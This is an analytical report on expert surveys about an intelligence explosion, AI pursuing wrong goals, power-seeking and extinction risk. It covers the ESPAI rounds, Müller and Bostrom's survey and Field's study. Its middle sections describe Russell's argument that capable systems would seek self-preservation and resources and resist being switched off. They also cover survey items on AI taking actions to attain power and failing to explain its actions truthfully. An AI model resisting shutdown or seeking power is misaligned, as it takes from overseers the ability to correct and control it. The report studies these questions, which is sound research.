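Past algorithmic progress may also have depended on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and co-authors that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If better algorithms help mainly on bigger machines, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would soon gain little from them. But companies may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips each year, and with a fixed stock they would have had reason to look for other kinds.

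AI agents' contributions already show diminishing returns. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and lists several researchers who think that agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work. METR let six AI models continue from a recent record with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. Contestants had already found the easy gains, which makes this a hard test, but a laboratory improving its own best training methods faces much the same problem.

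### Ten times faster within five years

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly a tenfold speed-up could come. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality raises the pace of progress by about 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings take

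4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The five-year period starts when AI does all AI research, and the calculation leaves out limits on compute and data. In the model, if β stays at 1.01, an r of only about 1.1 is enough to reach the tenfold pace within the survey's five-year limit. All three central estimates of r are higher than that, although all three credible intervals extend below it.

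The model accounts less well for the physical time that research takes. By the ninth doubling, software quality would be doubling in about two weeks, while a large training run can now last three months or more. Companies could partly avoid the delay by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues write that it is unclear how much these methods can help. They also warn that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

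An acceleration could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe such a "growth spurt", in which AI improves some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose a training run uses half its compute on a process that AI can optimise and half on one that it cannot. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for the first process, the run would still need half as much compute as before, so the gain would be twofold, well short of tenfold.

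The survey's claim is about technology as a whole, so a tenfold pace in AI alone would not meet it. The 17-month figure concerns AI software. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output, and consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term. Mathematics and programming could advance quickly while fields that depend on messy or slow feedback lagged behind. One interviewee made the same point about biology, chemistry and drug discovery, where confirming a result can take months or years of laboratory work. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

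Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for their interviewees as self-sustaining "exponential growth in AI capabilities", so the interviewees were not judging a tenfold claim. Exponential growth has a constant rate, so it is not an acceleration in the terms that Cunningham and colleagues use. Someone could expect an explosion in the interviews' sense but reject the one in ESPAI.

Forecasters who answered a more precise question were cautious. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (hardware and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. Among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, the median was 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic made a much bolder forecast in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end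 of 2028. His forecast does not cover how much faster progress would then be.

Defenders of the survey's argument can also point to hardware, since the argument is not limited to software. AI could design better chips, and income from AI products could pay for more of them. The total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could set off an explosion even if some tasks stayed hard to automate. Growth through hardware is slower, because making new chips and building data centres takes years. It also faces political resistance. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

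## How fast progress would follow human-level AI

The acceleration and superiority questions are about what would follow human-level AI, and they don't mention the feedback loop. Someone who doubts that AI improves itself can still give high answers to both, for example if they expect chips to keep getting cheaper.

### The wording of the two questions

AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire defines HLMI before both questions, and each question begins "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point." For the acceleration question, respondents give the chance that "the rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase" as a result of machine intelligence, with "by a factor of ten" as an example. They enter one percentage for "within two years of that point" and another for "within thirty years of that point".

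For the superiority question, respondents give the chance that, by each of the same two deadlines, there will be "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions". A note in brackets defines "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

Both questions assume that HLMI exists, so the answers are not forecasts for any calendar year. HLMI is defined by feasibility rather than adoption, so the two years start when machines *could* do every task. This matters more for the acceleration question than for the superiority question, which requires only that the machines exist. Technology as a whole cannot speed up until laboratories and factories use the machines, and putting them to use could take much of the two years.

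Respondents also had to decide how large an acceleration counts. The question mentions a factor of ten only as an example, so one person might include a fivefold increase and another might not. It doesn't specify the pace from which to measure the increase. If technology were already advancing three times as fast as today when HLMI arrived, reaching ten times today's pace would take only a further 3.3-fold increase, while a tenfold increase from that point would mean thirty times today's pace.

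Because of the note on cost, the condition in the superiority question is easier to meet than it looks. HLMI machines already do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the question is only how much better and cheaper they become. A machine that is only slightly better than the engineers it replaces, but costs a thousandth as much, would count as vastly better. If the cost of running a machine of given ability fell threefold a year, it would be nine times lower after two years and about 240 times lower after five.

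The question covered machines that are vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper than humans, so the answers are evidence for a weaker claim than the "far surpass" in Good's definition. People who read only the results may not realise this, because AI Impacts lists the answers under the heading "Probability of superintelligence", and Grace and colleagues describe the question without the note on cost.

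### The answers from 2016 to 2023

All figures in the table are medians.

| Event, assuming HLMI exists | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic acceleration within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic acceleration within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly better machines within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly better machines within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Only one of the four medians has changed since 2016, from 50% to 60%, and the change is hard to interpret. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a few respondents answering 60% instead of 50% could have caused it. The median was 60% again in 2023, when the group of respondents was largely new and much broader, which makes a real rise somewhat more likely. AI Impacts' notice of the 2024 round and Portfolio's account of it don't include answers to these two questions, so the 2023 figures are the latest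 known.

The median for acceleration is higher than the median for superiority at both deadlines. Respondents seem to think technology could speed up tenfold without machines being vastly better than people at everything. This could happen if companies ran millions of machine researchers, each about as good as a strong human one, or if machines far surpassed people in science but were only slightly better at plumbing. However, a huge and very cheap workforce would count as vastly better under the note on cost. The gap between the medians may therefore mean that many respondents judged superiority by ability alone.

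Grace and colleagues chart the spread of answers in an appendix but give only the medians as numbers. An older survey is more useful for seeing how much experts disagree about this.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose third question closely resembles the superiority question. Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which readers might associate with particular groups or opinions. ESPAI kept the term and the deadlines of 2 and 30 years, but changed the term's definition. The acceleration question has the same deadlines but no counterpart in the older survey.

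Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, then asked how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years after that, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". They called this superintelligence in their results but not in the question.

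They invited four groups, with very different results:

| Group | Invited | Replies | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 5% | 55% |
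| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 10% | 75% |

Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their replies once for each.

The overall median of 75% for superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI is misleading as a summary of expert opinion. In three of the four groups, the median was between 50% and 60%. The fourth group, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, gave 42% of the replies, and those conferences attracted people committed to the idea that AI research should aim at general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, but the median was 50% among the most cited authors, who most resemble the people ESPAI surveys.

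The most cited authors' 5% and 50% are close to ESPAI's 10% and 50% in 2016. The similarity is suggestive but not conclusive, because the older figures come from 29 people and differences between the questions could offset each other. Müller and Bostrom's two years begin earlier, when machines match a typical person in most professions, and the machines then have to overtake the best people in those professions. ESPAI's two years begin when machines already beat human workers at every task, but the machines then have to become vastly better than humans in all professions.

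Müller and Bostrom also published means and standard deviations. For a transition within 30 years, the mean probability was 62% and the standard deviation was 35 percentage points. Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have had a standard deviation of 29 points, so many respondents must have answered near one end of the scale or the other. For a transition within two years, the mean was 19%, almost twice the median, because a minority thought such a fast transition far more likely than the typical respondent did.

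Selection may have affected these results in other ways. The invitation stated that Bostrom would use the answers in a book called *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to reply, and three did. They compared those three answers with the rest only on the date of HLMI, so the check doesn't show whether people who expected slow progress afterwards were less likely to reply.

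### What the medians imply for year five

ESPAI respondents gave probabilities for 2 and 30 years, but the argument question concerns a period of less than five years. To compare them, one can draw a curve through the two medians and read off the value at year five. A common choice for waiting times is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/L)^k)

Here F(t) is the chance that the event has happened by *t* years after HLMI, L sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The two medians for the acceleration question, F(2) = 0.20 and F(30) = 0.80, fix both parameters:

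k = ln[ln(0.20) / ln(0.80)] / ln(30/2) ≈ 0.73

Substituting k ≈ 0.73 into the first condition gives L ≈ 15.6 years, so the chance by year five is 1 − exp(−(5/15.6)^0.73), or about 35%. For the superiority question, the medians of 10% and 60% give k ≈ 0.80 and L ≈ 33.5 years, so the chance by year five is about 20%.

| Years after HLMI | Dramatic acceleration | Vastly better machines |
|---|---|---|
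| 2 (median answer) | 20% | 10% |
| 5 (curve) | 35% | 20% |
| 10 (curve) | 51% | 32% |
| 20 (curve) | 70% | 48% |
| 30 (median answer) | 80% | 60% |

The figures in the three middle rows are interpolated between survey answers, so they depend on the choice of curve. AI Impacts did not ask respondents for them. At year five, a straight line between the medians gives 26% for acceleration and 15% for superiority, while a line that is straight on a logarithmic time scale gives 40% and 27%. The answers themselves imply only that the five-year chance of acceleration is between 20% and 80%.

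Whichever curve is fitted, the medians imply that the yearly chance of an event that hasn't yet happened falls over time. If that chance stayed constant, a 20% chance of acceleration within two years would grow to 96% within thirty years, and a 10% chance of superiority would grow to 79%. The actual medians are lower, at 80% and 60%, so the fitted values of k are below 1, the value that represents a constant yearly chance. Some respondents may think that if a jump doesn't happen early, some obstacle is probably holding it back. Others may think that it could never happen, which the fitted curve doesn't allow for because it always rises to 100%.

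### Why the argument question has a higher median

The curve gives a 35% chance of a dramatic acceleration within five years, while the median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" (41–60%) that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. These figures measure different things and need not match, even though the argument ends in a tenfold speed-up in less than five years.

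The intelligence explosion argument applies once AI systems actually do the research, while the acceleration question starts when machines could do it. If companies took years to put HLMI to work in laboratories, the argument could be correct and technology could still be advancing at close to its old pace five years after HLMI. The argument is also only that a tenfold speed-up "could" follow. In other ways the acceleration question is less demanding, since it counts any acceleration that results from machine intelligence and doesn't require the speed-up to exceed a factor of ten.

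In 2023 the answers also came from different people, so each median carries random error of its own.

Even if the same people had answered both questions and read them the same way, the medians might not have agreed, because medians from different questions can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent. The table shows three invented respondents, with year-five figures calculated by fitting the same type of curve to each person's two answers.

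| Respondent | Within 2 years | Within 5 years (own curve) | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 18% | 95% |
| B | 20% | 26% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 67% | 80% |
| Median | 20% | 26% | 80% |

The medians for 2 and 30 years are 20% and 80%, as in the survey, but no one in the table gave both of those answers. The median of the three five-year figures is 26%, whereas the curve through the two medians gives 35%. The same could be true of the real respondents. AI Impacts could avoid the problem by fitting a curve to each person's answers before taking a median, much as it does for HLMI dates.

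The gap between 35% and "about even" is therefore not evidence that respondents contradicted themselves. The forecast for full automation of labor is harder to explain. In 2023 the combined forecast put it 69 years after HLMI, yet the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. Such machines would seem able to automate every occupation. Different people answered these questions too, but random error could hardly explain a gap that large. The wording must have led people to imagine different things.

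### What respondents think drives AI progress

Answers to another set of questions help to explain why respondents expect progress to take longer than two years to speed up. In 2022, AI Impacts asked respondents how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if one input had been scarcer. The median answer was 25% less with half as much research effort, 50% less with half as much progress in algorithms, and 60% less if the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20.

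The first answer implies that extra researchers would help much less than proportionally. If progress depends on research effort raised to a power *a*, then halving effort leaves 75% of the progress when

0.5^a = 0.75, so a ≈ 0.42

On this assumption, making progress ten times faster through research effort alone would take about 260 times as much effort. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million automated researchers implies a far larger increase, in the thousands. These medians therefore don't rule out a fast acceleration in AI if companies can run that many machine researchers.

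The median answer on hardware is a better reason to expect delay. If respondents are right that cheaper computing mattered more than extra researchers, progress might not accelerate until more chips are available. Acceleration would then be unlikely within two years of HLMI but quite possible within thirty.

These estimates are rough, and going from answers about halving effort to a 260-fold increase is a long extrapolation. The questions also cover AI progress over a past decade, and technology as a whole might respond differently to many more machine researchers. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some respondents misunderstood the questions. But in that round too, the slower fall in hardware costs had the largest estimated effect of the five inputs AI Impacts asked about.

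### Years to decades

The same results can be summarized very differently depending on which of the two deadlines is used. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported only the medians for 30 years and wrote that both a dramatic acceleration and vastly better machines would "probably" come within that time. Grace and colleagues later concluded that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion. The two statements are compatible because the later one is about a rapid jump.

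The median answers gave a 20% chance that progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. For machines vastly better than humans, the figures were 10% and 60%. On the fitted curves, the chance reaches 50% about nine and a half years after HLMI for dramatic acceleration and about 21 years after HLMI for vastly better machines.

The typical respondent therefore thought a transition over years to decades was more likely than a dramatic acceleration within two years, but half of respondents gave the faster outcome at least a one in five chance.

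## Whether AI systems will have the wrong goals and seek power

Besides rapid progress, the classical argument assumes that AI systems will have goals people don't want and that they will seek power. A researcher can accept the claim about goals but not the one about power. ESPAI respondents judged both claims together when they read Stuart Russell's argument, and since 2023 AI Impacts has also asked about power-seeking separately.

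### Russell's argument about goals

The passage respondents read comes from Russell's short 2014 essay "Of Myths and Moonshine". Russell worries that machines will make very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective, not that they will become conscious. Human values are hard to write down, so the objective may not match them. Any sufficiently capable system will also prefer to keep existing and to acquire physical and computing resources, because that helps it succeed at its task. A system whose objective mentions only some of the things it controls will often push the others to extreme values. Russell compares this to King Midas, whose story shows that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

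A system can push a variable to an extreme value without being hostile. Suppose a system runs a factory and its objective is to maximize output, which equals 100 + 0.01*p*, where *p* is pollution in tonnes and can be anything up to 1,000. The system will choose 1,000 tonnes of pollution to raise output by 10%, because its objective includes no penalty for pollution. If the owner had included a penalty of 0.02 per tonne, the system would choose no pollution. Russell worries that people will leave something they care about out of the objective, and that a more capable system will find more ways to sacrifice it.

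AI Impacts then asked whether the argument "points at an important problem", how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem is, compared with other problems in AI. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, 41% called it a "very important problem" and 13% put it "among the most important problems in the field". The remaining 46% called it moderately important, unimportant or not a real problem. With a random error of about 3 percentage points, the 54% who rated it at least very important are a narrow but real majority. On difficulty, 36% said the problem was harder than others in AI and 21% much harder, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

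Respondents in 2022 also rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents had in 2016. The 2022 survey closed in August, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the public debate after the release cannot explain that year's higher ratings.

A researcher can consider a problem very important without thinking it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, because the value of the work also depends on how much it would achieve. Researchers who expect human-level AI in several decades may think that nobody can test a solution until the systems exist, or that a very hard problem will take a lot of effort and yield little progress. They are also comparing it with problems whose solutions would have immediate uses in medicine or robotics.

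The 54% is weaker evidence of what researchers think about power-seeking, because respondents gave one rating to a passage that contains both claims. Objectives that miss what people want are already a familiar problem. For example, a recommendation system that maximises clicks may promote articles that its users regret reading. A researcher could call Russell's problem very important for that reason alone and still think it absurd that an AI system would resist being switched off.

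### What AI systems will be like in 2043

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that some of the leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The traits concerned alignment (whether a system pursues the goals people intend), trustworthiness, predictability, self-direction, capability and how easily users can talk a system out of its restrictions. Respondents chose from five probability ranges, from "very unlikely" (below 10%) to "very likely" (above 90%). Between 649 and 667 people rated each trait, not counting a few who answered "I don't understand".

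| Trait | Likely or very likely | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82% | Likely or higher |
| Be able to talk like a human expert on most topics | 81% | Likely or higher |
| Frequently behave in ways that are surprising to humans | 69% | Likely or higher |
| Can be trusted to accurately explain their actions | At most half | Even chance |
| Take actions to attain power | Under half | Below even chance |
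| Each of the other six traits | | Even chance or higher |

The first three percentages come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues, and the medians beside them are calculated from those percentages. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one of the eleven traits with a median below even chance (40–60%). Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister trait because it is central to a prominent argument for extinction-level danger.

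Respondents therefore seem to accept one part of Russell's argument more than the other. More than four in five thought AI systems were likely to find unexpected ways to achieve a goal, which is close to what he describes in the Midas comparison. Power-seeking is the part that brings a system with a badly chosen objective into conflict with people. More than half of respondents gave it a chance of 40% or lower, even though one leading system seeking power would have been enough to count.

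The date may explain part of this scepticism. The combined forecast from the same round did not reach a 50% chance of HLMI until 2047, four years after the date in the question. Russell's claim concerns any "sufficiently capable" system, and respondents may have thought that the systems of 2043 would not be capable enough. The wording is also loose. A trading program that its owner had told to dominate a market would be taking actions to attain power, with no error in its goals. Respondents who counted such cases would have given higher answers than those who pictured a machine rebelling against its makers.

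Wrong goals are less dangerous if people can detect them. AI Impacts asked 912 respondents whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. It defined this as the system correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand. Of these respondents, 26% thought this very unlikely, 35% thought it unlikely, and 20% gave it better than even odds. The median answer was higher for 2043, but that question asked only about "at least some" systems, so the difference is not good evidence that respondents expected much progress by then.

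### Whether respondents knew the concepts

The claim about self-preservation and resources is called instrumental convergence. If respondents had never encountered the idea, a low rating for power-seeking might reflect a first impression more than a considered objection. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, who also led the later interviews about the feedback loop, tested how well AI experts know such ideas. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe.

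Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and people from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated their knowledge of four safety concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

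| Concept | Meaning | Had at most heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to control and evaluate systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
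| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract reports that only 21% of the surveyed experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. In total, 37% knew at least a little about it. Still, most of them did not know the term for a central step in the argument for catastrophe.

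People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Field also asked about four machine learning concepts, and 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the textbook name for choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data. Many of these people do this at work. Similarly, 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", more than twice the share who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.

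Field's statement has no deadline, which may explain why 51% agreed with it even though ESPAI's median for power-seeking is low. A researcher could agree with the statement and still think that no system will be advanced enough by 2043. With about 100 answers, the 51% also has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements are about goals and control. The last three columns show average ratings.

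| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
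| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups differ least on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, and far more on whether people could switch off a misbehaving system and whether the risks are overstated. If this is right, much of the dispute between safety researchers and other experts is about whether people would notice a system with bad goals and be able to stop it. Safety researchers almost unanimously rejected the statement about the off switch, as one would expect from people who have read that a capable system has reason to prevent its own shutdown. But this comparison rests on very few safety researchers. Their printed averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came through the same fellowship.

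Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, against 41% of the rest, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, against 41% of the others, but only about 23 people were in the first group and this gap could be chance. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

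The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped to settle this, in which each respondent read one randomly chosen text. The texts were Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which ESPAI also uses; a warning about technology in general by Bill Joy; an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* that describes a near-future scenario; and, as a control, a WIRED article that mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading. They found Russell's text the most convincing, but the changes in opinion were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The result still counts against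 the idea that one short explanation is enough to change many experts' minds.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 AI researchers how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". The question doesn't specify whose concerns or which risks, so respondents may have been thinking of public fears about killer robots rather than concerns like Russell's.

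### How wrong goals rank among other concerns

In 2023 AI Impacts also described eleven scenarios to 1,345 respondents and asked whether each deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Two scenarios involve systems with the wrong goals. In one, a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe because people did not set its goals correctly. In the other, such systems gain great power and people make fewer of the decisions. Portfolio reports answers to the same kind of question from the 2024 round.

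| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern, 2023 | Substantial or extreme concern, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
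| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
| The two wrong-goals scenarios | Over 30% each | 46% and 43% |

Most of the scenarios that worried respondents most are about what people do with AI. If a group uses AI to design a virus, the system is doing what its users ask, so solving Russell's problem would not stop them. Grace and colleagues rank the 2023 scenarios from most to least extreme concern, with a catastrophe caused by wrongly set goals seventh and the loss of human decision-making tenth.

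This ranking measures concern rather than probability. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents might rate a scenario as concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which. For example, a researcher might be 95% sure that deepfakes will spread and expect the harm to be serious but bearable, while seeing a 5% chance of a catastrophe from wrong goals that would be a thousand times worse. Multiplying probability by harm makes the catastrophe the greater worry by a factor of more than 50, even though it is much less likely. The scale also stops at "extreme", so a researcher who considers both scenarios extremely concerning cannot show that one is much worse.

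The ratings also cover only the next thirty years. In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI within 24 years, so many respondents must have expected it near the end of that period or later. They could reasonably have given wrong goals a low rating for those thirty years but a high one for the following thirty.

Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. That is compatible with the ESPAI ratings, because an open question records only what comes first to mind. Someone who names deepfakes first may still think that wrong goals deserve substantial concern, as more than four in ten ESPAI respondents did in 2024. Both results show that AI with the wrong goals is not what most researchers worry about first.

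### More research on safety

AI Impacts asked respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. It defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, beyond any reduction in risk that already comes from improving their capabilities.

| Round | Answers | "More" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
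| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |
| 2024 | Not reported by Portfolio | 72% |

The rise of 19 points between 2016 and 2022 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The later increases are small enough to be random. Strong support grew even faster. According to AI Impacts, a third of respondents in both 2022 and 2023 wanted "much more" priority for safety research, more than double the share in 2016. Most of this shift came before ChatGPT, as did most of the change in ratings of Russell's problem.

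The definition is broad, however. Besides research on long-term existential risks, the examples that respondents read include making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and policy research on how AI can benefit the public. In 2023 half of the respondents also saw an example about detecting and reducing bias in AI models, which did not significantly change the answers. A researcher who dismisses the idea that AI will seek power could still want much more work on most of these topics.

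The survey's broad definition of safety research helps to explain why 70% of respondents wanted more of it, even though respondents did not generally think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The two questions also called for different comparisons. Respondents had to weigh Russell's problem against the rest of the field, including their own specialty. For safety research, they only had to say whether society should do more than it does now, without naming anything that should receive less.

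Support for more safety research did not translate into majority support for slower AI progress. In 2023, when asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 34% chose slower and 34% faster, and the share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

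## How likely extinction or a comparable outcome is judged to be

ESPAI has four questions about catastrophe, the last step of the classical argument. One, about the long-run impact of AI, comes near the start of the questionnaire. The other three are versions of an extinction question, and each respondent gets one of them at random at the end. AI Impacts reports that in 2023, 97% of respondents answered the long-run impact question and 95% answered an extinction question.

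### The four questions

In the long-run impact question, respondents say how positive or negative they expect the existence of HLMI to be for humanity overall in the long run. They divide 100% among five outcomes: "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

In all three extinction questions, respondents gave their probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differ in the stated cause and in whether they include a deadline.

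| Version | Cause | Deadline | First used |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question | "future AI advances" | None | 2022 |
| Loss-of-control question | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 2022 |
| 100-year question | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 2023 |

None of the questions measures the chance of literal extinction alone. AI Impacts added disempowerment to cover any scenario that would effectively end humanity, including ones with survivors. It acknowledges that extinction's share of the probability is unclear and may be low, since some respondents named other outcomes in their written comments. The questionnaire also doesn't define "disempowerment". If people lived in comfort forever but machines made every important decision, one researcher might count that as permanent and severe disempowerment, and another might call it a good outcome.

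### The answers from 2016 to 2024

The rows for the long-run impact question show the probability respondents assigned to "extremely bad". A dash means the sources used here give no number.

| Question | Year | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact | 2016 | 5% | – | – | – |
| Long-run impact | 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% | 559 |
| Long-run impact | 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2,704 |
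| General | 2022 | 5% | – | – | 149 |
| General | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 1,321 |
| General | 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | – | – |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 10% | – | – | 162 |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 10% | – | 51% | 661 |
| 100-year | 2023 | 5% | – | 41% | 655 |
| All three extinction versions | 2024 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% | 1,489 |

Most of the 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues, who show the means for the extinction questions only in a bar chart. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) recalculated the 16.2% figure from the public data. The 2024 figures come second-hand from Portfolio and SMARTmania, neither of which gives separate results for the loss-of-control and 100-year questions.

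Researchers' answers vary widely. On the general question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk. In 2024 the mean was 18%, and most of it came from the more worried half of respondents. The 49% who answered below 10% contributed at most 5 of those 18 percentage points, so the other 51% must have averaged at least 26%.

When asked in 2023 about AI's long-run impact, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

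In 2023, the long-run impact question drew lower answers than the general one, with a mean of 9% against 16.2%. Higher answers might be expected, because the long-run question assumes that HLMI arrives and its worst category is not limited to extinction and disempowerment. One plausible reason for the lower answers is that the question has a separate category for outcomes that are "on balance bad", where some respondents may have put milder forms of disempowerment.

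#### The fall in 2023

The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run impact was 5% in every round from 2016 to 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave 10% or more fell by ten percentage points. The fall is more than four times its standard error, so random error is not a good explanation. The fall is surprising because ChatGPT was released and public alarm about AI grew between the two rounds.

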